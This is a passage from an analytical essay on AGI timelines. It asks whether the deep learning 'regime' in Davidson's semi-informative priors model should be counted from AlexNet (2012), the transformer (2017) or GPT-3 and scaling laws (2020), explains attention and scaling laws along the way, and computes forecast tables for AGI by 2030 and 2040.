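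These dates also fit poorly with a regime that began in 2012. If the count starts at the end of that year and the median is 2040, h is 28, far below Davidson's 299. The formula then reaches 10% by early 2016 and doesn't reach 90% until 2264, while the respondents' medians were 2022 and 2075. They thought both early success and a very long wait were less likely than the formula implies, as one would expect from people who thought the field still had some steps to take before AGI was within reach. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these medians, and 16.5% of respondents chose "never" for the 90% mark, so the respondents' actual views had a longer tail, though this doesn't affect the mismatch at the early end.

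By 2018, AlexNet was a familiar enough starting point for deep learning to appear as one in the title of a survey paper, Alom, Taha and colleagues' *The History Began from AlexNet*. The paper says in its abstract that the history of deep learning began in 2012, but in its introduction that deep learning developed largely from 2006 onward. Its timeline of neural networks starts in 1943 and ends with AlexNet, the eighth entry.

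## 2017: the transformer

After AlexNet, most AI researchers moved to neural networks. They mostly used convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, for text. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, described a translation system that used neither. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) named the design the transformer.

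### How attention works

A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens. In "Maria filled the kettle because she wanted tea", for example, the vector for "she" needs some information from "Maria".

To do this, the layer calculates three vectors for each token. Roughly speaking, the query describes the information a token needs, the key describes the information it can supply, and the value is that information. The network learns how to calculate all three during training.

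To update "she", the layer multiplies its query by the key of each token, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives one score per token. It divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the vectors, because long vectors tend to produce large scores, which can make training stall. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The output is the average of the values, using those weights. If the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole calculation is

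Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The standard transformer runs attention eight times in parallel in each layer, with separately learned queries, keys and values. Some of these "heads" seemed to link pronouns to the nouns they referred to. After attention, a small conventional network processes each token's vector separately. Attention doesn't account for word order, so the transformer adds numbers encoding each token's position to its vector.

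### Why transformers train in parallel

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text and updates it after every word. It can't calculate the summary after word 500 until it has the one after word 499, so a 500-word text takes 500 steps in sequence, however many processors are available. A transformer compares every word with every other in a single matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

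During training, the correct translation is already available, so the network can learn to predict all its words at the same time. A mask hides the later words from each position to prevent cheating. (When it translates a new sentence, the transformer still has to produce one word after another.)

Attention also shortens the route between distant words. In a recurrent network, information from the first word has to survive 499 updates to reach the 500th, but an attention layer connects the two directly. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

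### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale up to 100. Training compute is in FLOP.

| System | English to German | Training cost | English to French | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single network | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
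| Best earlier group of networks | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The large transformer trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It clearly beat earlier systems at translating English into German. Its French result is less certain, because the paper gives a BLEU score of 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the main text, and 41.0 would put the transformer behind the best earlier ensemble of networks. Even so, training it took about a fiftieth of the compute used for that ensemble.

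### The case for starting the count in 2017

The argument for 2012 was that a single learning procedure might work on most cognitive tasks, but researchers still had to design a different network for each type of data. A transformer can work on anything that can be turned into a sequence of tokens, including patches of an image, lines of code or the movements of a robot. OpenAI's Codex wrote programs in 2021, and in 2022 DeepMind's Gato used one transformer to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. *Transformadores* (2023), a Spanish-language introduction, describes the transformer as a generalist architecture that can combine different types of data.

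On this view, 2017 is the first year anyone had a design that could in principle learn every kind of mental work, and earlier failures are evidence only about less general designs.

A collection of narrow systems would also meet Davidson's definition of AGI, and researchers could have tried to build one from convolutional and recurrent networks. A general design makes the job much easier because every improvement helps with many tasks, but this advantage only justifies a lower h. Discarding the failures before 2017 requires the stronger claim that the older designs could not have produced AGI.

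### How much better are transformers?

The most relevant evidence for that stronger claim is a comparison with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent design before 2017. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, trained to predict the next token in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens near the beginning of a passage but worse on later ones, so they were weaker at using a long stretch of earlier text. That would be a serious handicap for a system meant to do a person's job, which usually involves keeping track of much more than a few paragraphs. The comparison doesn't prove that no recurrent network could have kept track of that much.

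Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the advantage in training compute. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same language model performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find which inventions were responsible. Most of those they tested, such as better ways of encoding position, each made a small transformer less than twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, improved efficiency only about eightfold at small scale.

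The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, increased with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017 and about 352 times at those of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch accounts for 72% of the progress that could be traced up to 2023. Without four later refinements, the transformer still improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern version. This supports 2017 over later dates, at least in terms of network design.

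The larger figures depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, less than half as many as AlexNet, and used the results to estimate efficiency at around 10^22 FLOP. They warn that small errors in the slopes would change the multipliers considerably, and that researchers have spent far less effort on learning to scale LSTMs than transformers. On the other hand, the multipliers count only arithmetic, so they leave out the time that parallel training saves, which was a large part of the transformer's appeal.

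Training compute was doubling about every six months, so the 77-fold gain equalled roughly three years of growth, and the 352-fold gain a little over four. If LSTMs could have reached the same abilities with more computation, the transformer brought those abilities forward by a few years. In that case it sped up progress within the regime that AlexNet began, and a forecaster can represent this by giving later years more weight. If LSTMs would have stalled on long texts however much computation they had, the case for a new start date is much stronger. Experiments with such small networks can't settle which is true.

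Gundlach and colleagues' result may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts in its appendix that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because developers were already scaling up and so looked for methods that worked well at scale. In that case, growing budgets were partly responsible for the transformer's success.

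### What the leading models of 2026 use

Nine years later, the transformer is still the foundation of language models, though many developers now replace much of its attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Chinese company Alibaba, examined 59 releases from 14 model families. It found a growing number of hybrids, which combine full attention with mechanisms that need less computation, but also found that high-performing models still rely on looking up individual earlier tokens, as the original transformer did. The survey's evidence comes from models with published designs, and the others are marked as undisclosed.

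Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 69 use "linear attention", which compresses the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. The Korean model Solar Open 2 has the same three-to-one mix. Its developers report in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that the mix lets it handle a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation that full attention would need.

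About three-quarters of the layers in these models are recurrent, since they use a fixed-size memory that the network updates token by token. The transformer was supposed to replace recurrence. These newer recurrent layers are much better than LSTMs and can train in parallel, but their success makes it harder to dismiss the failures of recurrent networks on the grounds that recurrence was a dead end. That argument still has some support, because even these hybrids need some full attention.

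### Other events that compete for the date

Vaswani and colleagues wrote mainly about translation and included a shorter experiment on analysing the grammar of English sentences. They mentioned images, audio and video only as future plans. Specialists also seem to have seen the transformer at first as a tool for language tasks. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a review first released that August and later revised, credits it with faster training and good results on tasks from translation to parsing.

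The transformer's wider importance became clearer in 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT showed that a transformer trained on large amounts of ordinary text could be adapted to many language tasks. *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) dates the rapid growth of language models from BERT's arrival. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues found a similar turning point across 238 notable systems. The number of weights doubled about every 39 months until 2018 and every four months from then until 2022, with language models among the leaders. The four-month figure is partly due to a cluster of enormous models that began with GPT-3. Without them, the doubling time was eight months, still much shorter than before 2018.

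An earlier analysis, which Sevilla and colleagues summarise, puts the jump in the growth of language models between 2016 and 2018. That range includes the transformer but begins before it, so the timing alone can't show that the transformer was the cause.

Another candidate is late 2015, when DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo began what Sevilla and colleagues call the large-scale era, a series of very expensive company projects. These used 10 to 100 times as much computation as other notable systems of the time. The trend they fitted to 16 of these systems starts at 4 × 10^21 FLOP, over a hundred times what the large transformer used two years later. If the willingness to spend heavily on a single training run is what mattered, AlphaGo is a better starting point than the transformer.

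However, Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical test. They also found that among record-setting systems alone, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015. This suggests the apparent break may come from how they divided the data.

### What researchers expected at the time

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine learning researchers from May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and a year before the transformer. Of the 1,634 people contacted, all of whom had published at two leading conferences, 352 replied. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is close to Davidson's definition of AGI. The combined forecast gave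 a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by about 2061. Two-thirds of respondents thought the field had moved faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, which suggests that many had noticed the acceleration without concluding that AGI was near.

A second survey gives some idea of how the transformer's first two years affected these forecasts. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, collected most of their answers in the autumn of 2019, after BERT and GPT-2 came out. Their 296 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method, the date was 2058, which was not significantly different. The new question also required slightly less of AI, asking about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which should have produced an earlier date if nothing else had changed. Forty-nine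 people answered both surveys, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though a shift in such a small group could be due to chance.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts far more than those three years did. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation. That should mean nearly the same thing as the question the other respondents answered, but the 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45.

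Forecasts about language did change. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect advances based on the transformer, although the respondents didn't give this as a reason. The researchers surveyed in 2019 seem to have noticed that machines were getting better at writing, but they didn't take it as a sign that AGI would come sooner.

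## 2020: scaling laws and GPT-3

By 2019 it was clear that larger transformers made better language models, but it was much harder to predict how good the next one would be for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas for predicting this in January 2020. In May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2.

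### What a scaling law predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because that would require predicting every token with certainty and text is partly unpredictable. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the training compute.

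Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from the web. When they allocated each compute budget as efficiently as possible, the loss L closely followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula is a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage.

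A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 for ten, which means that the probability the model assigns to the right token typically rises from about 7% to 9%. Halving the loss requires 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. If compute doubles every six months, that takes ten years.

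The team found similar power laws for the number of weights, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40. A developer could therefore expect a bigger budget to lower the loss without a new design. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, with a model about five times larger and twice as much data for each tenfold rise.

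### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its weights for every token. It trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 600,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. To get a translation, for instance, they could give the model some English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence on its own.

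With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions. Memorisation can't explain much of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. GPT-3 also scored 86% on a test that requires supplying the last word of a passage, compared with a previous best of 68%. Part of that test was in the training data, but removing the overlap barely changed the score. Other researchers had recently cited small gains on the same test as evidence that ever larger models were not the way forward. People trying to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

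GPT-3 also failed at some simple tasks. It could almost never spell a word backwards, and it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

The loss stayed close to the predicted curve for two more orders of magnitude of compute. This was a real test because Kaplan and colleagues knew their formulas contradicted each other at large scale. Above around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed, so at least one had to fail by that point. They considered the point very uncertain and still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days a few months later.

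### The case for starting the count in 2020

A defender of 2020 can accept Davidson's criterion, that the count starts when people begin trying to build AGI, but be stricter about what qualifies as trying. In 1975, working on AGI mostly meant looking for an idea that might work, and nobody could estimate what another million dollars would achieve. By mid-2020, a laboratory had a single training procedure that produced a model able to handle many tasks, and a formula for how much the model's predictions would improve with more compute. On this view, the first serious attempts to build AGI began in 2020, and earlier failures are weak evidence about whether those attempts will succeed.

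The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known version of the underlying argument that year in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, though not as an argument about start dates. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train ever larger networks, because such behaviour helps with the training task.

For language models, the argument starts from what a model has to learn to keep lowering its loss. It learns letter frequencies and spelling first, because they help with almost every prediction, then grammar, and then facts. The remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. Learning to match "she" to a woman's name improves the average prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice a mismatch. Gwern estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character.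 To match them, a model would have to follow arguments and understand causes and motives, since some of the text depends on these.

Gwern had never found this convincing, because it might take more text than exists, or absurdly large models. GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, which was evidence that progress was possible at a realistic price. Gwern's essay also suggests that recurrent networks would probably have worked, and that transformers mainly made training cheaper. If so, 2020 is a better start date than 2017, because what researchers had lacked was the compute and the willingness to devote it to one model.

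### Who disagreed

Many people in the field were unimpressed by GPT-3. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a huge model for moderate gains on benchmarks. A more detailed dissent, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, accepted that people would make wonderful things with larger models. It predicted that these models would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and might one day be a component of an AGI, but wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

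According to Gwern, the large laboratories were also slow to follow. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by inventing the parts of a mind one at a time and then scaling each of them, while Google Brain was more interested in research it could soon use in products. These are an outsider's guesses about what the laboratories believed, but Gwern also notes that five months after GPT-3's announcement, nobody else had released a comparable model with more than 17 billion weights.

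This is a problem for the view that serious efforts began in 2020, because at first there was essentially only one. One could still defend 2020 by arguing that the start date depends on when a workable method and a way to measure its returns existed, however few people used them, but by that standard 2020 may be too late.

### Earlier scaling laws

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported similar regularities in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained versions of leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. In all four areas the error fell as a power law of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, so ten times as much data cut the error by 15% to 55%. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but didn't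 make it steeper. The team recommended using such curves to estimate the data and computing power needed to reach a target accuracy.

Their findings had precedents too. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) cites several earlier studies that found power laws relating error to the amount of data, the first from 2015. Hestness and colleagues saw signs of such a power law in a 2001 language experiment.

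Kaplan and colleagues went further. They worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and fitted the compute trend over eight orders of magnitude. GPT-3 then showed that the trend continued and that one model could do many tasks from examples in a prompt. A forecaster who cares mainly about the measured return could reasonably start in 2017. The case for 2020 also depends on the general method, which GPT-3 demonstrated far more convincingly than any system available in 2017.

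### The 2022 revision

Part of the 2020 recipe turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should therefore be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the same compute as the 280-billion-weight Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

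The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per weight. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate one of the team's three estimates, disputes that estimate's stated precision, but the advice to scale model size and data together has held up better.

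The revision is only a modest objection to a 2020 start. It shows that laboratories were still learning how to use their compute, but also that the available returns were better than the 2020 formulas predicted.

### Lower loss is not AGI

A more serious problem is that the formulas predict loss, and nobody knows what loss would amount to AGI, or whether any would. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to find out whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and that smooth progress in loss could hide abrupt changes in performance. For example, GPT-3's loss improved smoothly with size, but the second-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80%. A comment in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* calls scores on practical tasks "wildly jumpy" even when researchers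 combine them.

Human performance at predicting text is a possible but distant target. Gwern calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reduce its loss by about 30%, and thought this would still fall short of human level. Even a model that predicted text as well as a person might not be able to do a person's job, which Davidson's definition of AGI requires. The scaling laws therefore gave laboratories a good estimate of how much better models would predict text if they spent more, but a much worse estimate of how close that spending would bring them to AGI.

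### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use scaling laws but are more cautious about how far the laws apply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes them as local empirical models because their slopes can differ between settings. In the 2022 revision, Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best model for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore do better with a smaller model trained on more data than the 2022 ratio implies.

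Laboratories now also scale up kinds of training other than next-token prediction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably didn't start from a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors, meaning one that had finished the initial stage of learning to predict text. This suggests that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. This is an outsider's inference about one model, but it fits the expectation of Brown and colleagues in 2020 that scaling prediction alone would probably hit limits. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, human feedback and images.

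The 2020 formulas don't measure the returns from reinforcement learning. If the current approach to AGI depends on reinforcement learning, 2020 marks the start of only part of that approach, and the same reasoning could support a later start date, such as 2024.

### How forecasts moved after GPT-3

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (August 2022). In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

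One of her reasons was surprisingly fast progress. She had also decided that AI could be transformative with less ability than she had assumed, and that training on short tasks might be enough. So GPT-3 and its successors explain only part of the ten-year shift.

Her 2020 model underestimated another source of progress, better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she had assumed that they would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a gain of less than fourfold and the second more than 200-fold. A forecaster who relied on the scaling laws alone would have missed this, because those laws describe how performance improves with more compute when the method is fixed.

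Surveys of machine learning researchers show a different pattern. The organisation AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 question about when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers between 12 June and 3 August 2022, more than two years after GPT-3's announcement. AI Impacts ran further rounds in 2023 and December 2024, and published the December 2024 results in September 2026.

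| Answers collected | Year with a 50% chance | Change from previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 1 year earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 5 years earlier |

The date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, a period that includes BERT, the scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single survey round. The pattern is even clearer in the answers about when machines could take over every occupation. That date moved later, from about 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, and then earlier, to 2116 in 2023.

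OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys in the table. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3, so the researchers may have been responding to a method that was already two years old, or to how much better the newer models had become. The dates can't distinguish these explanations, but they give little support to the idea that most researchers recognised 2020 as the start of a new regime at the time.

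## AGI by 2030 and 2040 from each date, counting in years

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years since 1956, 26 since 2000, 14 since 2012, nine since 2017 and six since 2020. The table uses these counts as n in the formula m/(h + n + m), where m, the number of years left, is four to the end of 2030 and 14 to the end of 2040. The results are calculations, not published forecasts.

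| Count starts at the end of | h = 1, by 2030 | h = 1, by 2040 | h = 19, by 2030 | h = 19, by 2040 | h = 299, by 2030 | h = 299, by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 5% | 16% | 4% | 14% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 2000 | 13% | 34% | 8% | 24% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| 2012 | 21% | 48% | 11% | 30% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 2017 | 29% | 58% | 13% | 33% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 2020 | 36% | 67% | 14% | 36% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

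Setting h to 1 gives Laplace's rule, and 299 is Davidson's central case. The middle value, 19, gives a first-trial probability of 1/20. It suits someone who thought, when the new methods appeared, that those methods had an even chance of producing AGI within about two decades.

Starting in 2020 instead of 2012 raises the 2040 forecast by 19 percentage points under Laplace's rule, but barely changes it when h is 299. The choice among 2012, 2017 and 2020 therefore matters only to someone who expected success within a decade or two of the start.

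Even then, the choice of start date matters less than the uncertainty about h. Counting from 2012 with h at 11 gives the same forecast as counting from 2020 with h at 19, so moving between the earliest and latest dates is equivalent to changing h by eight years. Nobody knows h to within eight years, so arguing about whether AlexNet or GPT-3 opened the regime mostly distracts from the harder question of how long the regime should take to produce AGI.

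### If AGI needs several achievements

The formula makes success most likely in a regime's first year, and this assumption is least plausible when the regime is young. Davidson tests a more realistic version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting. Each achievement has its own count, and AGI arrives when the last one is achieved. The model assumes that the achievements are independent and uses only the information that at least one is still missing.

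For a regime that began in 2020, requiring two achievements while keeping the same overall median can raise or lower the chance of AGI by 2040, depending on h. The chance rises from 36% to 40% with a median of 19 years, but falls from 4.4% to 1.7% with a median of 299 years. This is because requiring two achievements moves probability from the earliest years to later ones. Six years is a good part of a 19-year wait, so the delay is mostly over by 2026. It is a tiny part of a 299-year wait, so the next 14 years still fall in the early years, when AGI is unlikely. A forecaster who combines a recent start date with Davidson's central h should treat even 4.4% as rather high.

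### Reasons to expect a short wait

For AI research as a whole, Davidson thinks a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be difficult to justify, which implies an h of at least 49. The 1/50 reflects an optimistic reading of his most relevant comparison, which gives an ambitious field an even chance of succeeding within 50 years. With h at 49, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 18% counting from 2012 and 20% counting from 2020, so the choice of start date makes little difference. Justifying the higher probabilities in the table would require a reason to expect a shorter wait from the start of the deep learning regime than from the start of AI research.

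A late start weakens one of Davidson's reasons for keeping the first-trial probability below 1/20. He argues that higher values make the failures so far implausibly strong evidence that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/20, an initial 20% chance that AGI is impossible rises to 52% by 2020 if the count starts in 1956, but only to 25% by the end of 2026 if it starts in 2020. A late start therefore makes a short wait for AGI harder to rule out, though it gives no reason to expect one.

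A possible positive reason is the groundwork that earlier researchers laid. The eleven successful fields in Davidson's comparison took a median of 75 years, and AI was 56 years old at the end of 2012. The difference, 19 years, happens to be the middle value of h in the table. But this estimate is too generous, because the list contains only successes, and a field that has gone 56 years without succeeding is more likely to be a slow one. The argument also counts the early decades as progress but not as failures. That can be coherent, since researchers may have spent those decades building tools that gave them no real chance of AGI at the time. But then h depends on how much of the work they finished, which elapsed time doesn't measure.

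Faster growth in research is a better reason for a low h. If the number of AI researchers grows by 16% a year, Davidson's high-end assumption, each calendar year is worth about three and a half years in an ordinary field. The highest first-trial probability he prefers, 1/100 per ordinary year, then implies an h of about 28 calendar years. Counting from 2020 gives a 29% chance of AGI by 2040. This argument makes no claim about deep learning, so it doesn't support a late start date. The forecaster could just as well use an h of 28 from 1956, which gives 12.5%.

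Low values of h also have a base-rate problem. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he puts the expected number arriving within ten years below 0.5. If all ten had just entered a new regime with an h of 19, each would have a 34% chance of arriving in its first decade, for an expected total of 3.4. So a forecaster who gives deep learning an h of 19 needs a reason that doesn't apply to every field with a promising new method.

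*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) makes a similar objection to giving AGI a 10% chance within ten years simply because the future is uncertain. The same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a breakdown of the financial system. With enough such items, at least one extraordinary event becomes nearly certain, which doesn't fit the historical record. The essay gave AGI no more than 1–2%. A reader replied that AI performance and hardware had started growing much faster around 2012, and that there was good evidence for 10%. At the end of 2018, counting from 2012, a 10% chance within ten years corresponds to an h of 84. So the reader's forecast implied a wait of several decades, even though the reader was arguing for shorter timelines.

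Finally, a forecaster might think AGI is near because language models can now do a great deal of skilled work, and choose a low h for that reason. This may well be the best argument for a low h, but it gives up the outside view. It also makes the start date matter little, because a forecaster who can judge how close current systems are to AGI has better evidence than a count of failed years.

### Averaging over several dates

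A forecaster who can't choose among the dates can give each one some weight and then, as in Davidson's averages, adjust the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The chance that a regime passes its first n years without success is h/(h + n). Under Laplace's rule this is 1/15 for a regime that began in 2012, 1/10 for one that began in 2017 and 1/7 for one that began in 2020. If the three start with equal weights, multiplying each weight by its chance and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives:

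| Start date | Initial weight | Weight if 2026 ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 33% | 22% |
| 2017 | 33% | 32% |
| 2020 | 33% | 46% |

The combined chance of AGI is then 31% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Equal weights would have given 29% and 58%, so the update makes little difference to the forecast.

The weight shifts towards 2020 because fewer years have passed without AGI since then than since 2012 or 2017. The calculation treats AGI as impossible before each start date, so earlier years don't count against it. The shift doesn't reflect anything about GPT-3. If a regime starting at the end of 2026 were added as a fourth possibility with an equal initial weight, its weight would rise from 25% to 76%, because no years would count against it. Laplace's rule therefore favours whichever start date is latest, which is a good reason to distrust the rule here.

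A more plausible mixture puts half the initial weight on Davidson's central case, which counts from 1956 with h = 299, and half on a new regime with h = 19.

| New regime began in | Weight on the new regime after 2026 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 42% | 5% | 15% |
| 2017 | 46% | 6% | 17% |
| 2020 | 48% | 7% | 19% |

Nearly all of the forecast for 2040 comes from the new regime, since the 1956 count contributes only about two percentage points. The initial weight the forecaster gives the new regime therefore matters more than the regime's start date. With a 2020 start, lowering that weight from 50% to 25% cuts the chance of AGI by 2040 from 19% to 11%, and increasing the weight to 75% raises the chance to 27%. Moving the start from 2012 to 2020 adds only about four or five points.

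### If the right regime has not begun

Some researchers think today's methods will never produce AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten thought the missing piece was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Others thought this was more a matter of cost than of missing science.

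LeCun's view, as the essay describes it, rules out 2017 and 2020 as start dates more clearly than it rules out 2012. The failures since AlexNet still count if AGI will come from deep learning in some other form. But if AGI needs an idea as new as deep learning was, the count hasn't started, and failures up to now are very weak evidence of what will happen once it does.

The essay replies that a new paradigm needn't be far away. It uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will typically last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine years, with a 25% chance of it within three. The essay dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes the median wait for an advance on that scale 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. On this argument, people who think AGI requires a new paradigm should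 still take AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s seriously.

Lindy's Law is the same formula with h set to zero, since 3/(9 + 3) is 25%. It gives a 31% chance of an advance as big as the transformer by 2030 and a 61% chance by 2040. Like Laplace's rule, it depends heavily on where the count starts. The essay's list of landmarks also includes chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and counting from 2024 would make the median wait two years. But the list has nothing between 1967 and 2010. A forecaster who applied Lindy's Law in 1976 would have given the next landmark a 79% chance of arriving by 2010. A wait that long still had a 21% chance, but it shows how loose the estimate is.

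AGI could also arrive well after a new paradigm does. If the wait for the paradigm follows Lindy's Law from 2017, and AGI then takes a median of 19 more years, the chance of AGI is about 2.5% by 2030 and 18% by 2040. The corresponding figures for a regime that began in 2020 are 14% and 36%. Someone who thinks the right regime hasn't begun would therefore cut the 2040 forecast by about half and the 2030 forecast by much more. Someone evenly split between the two views would get 8% and 27%.

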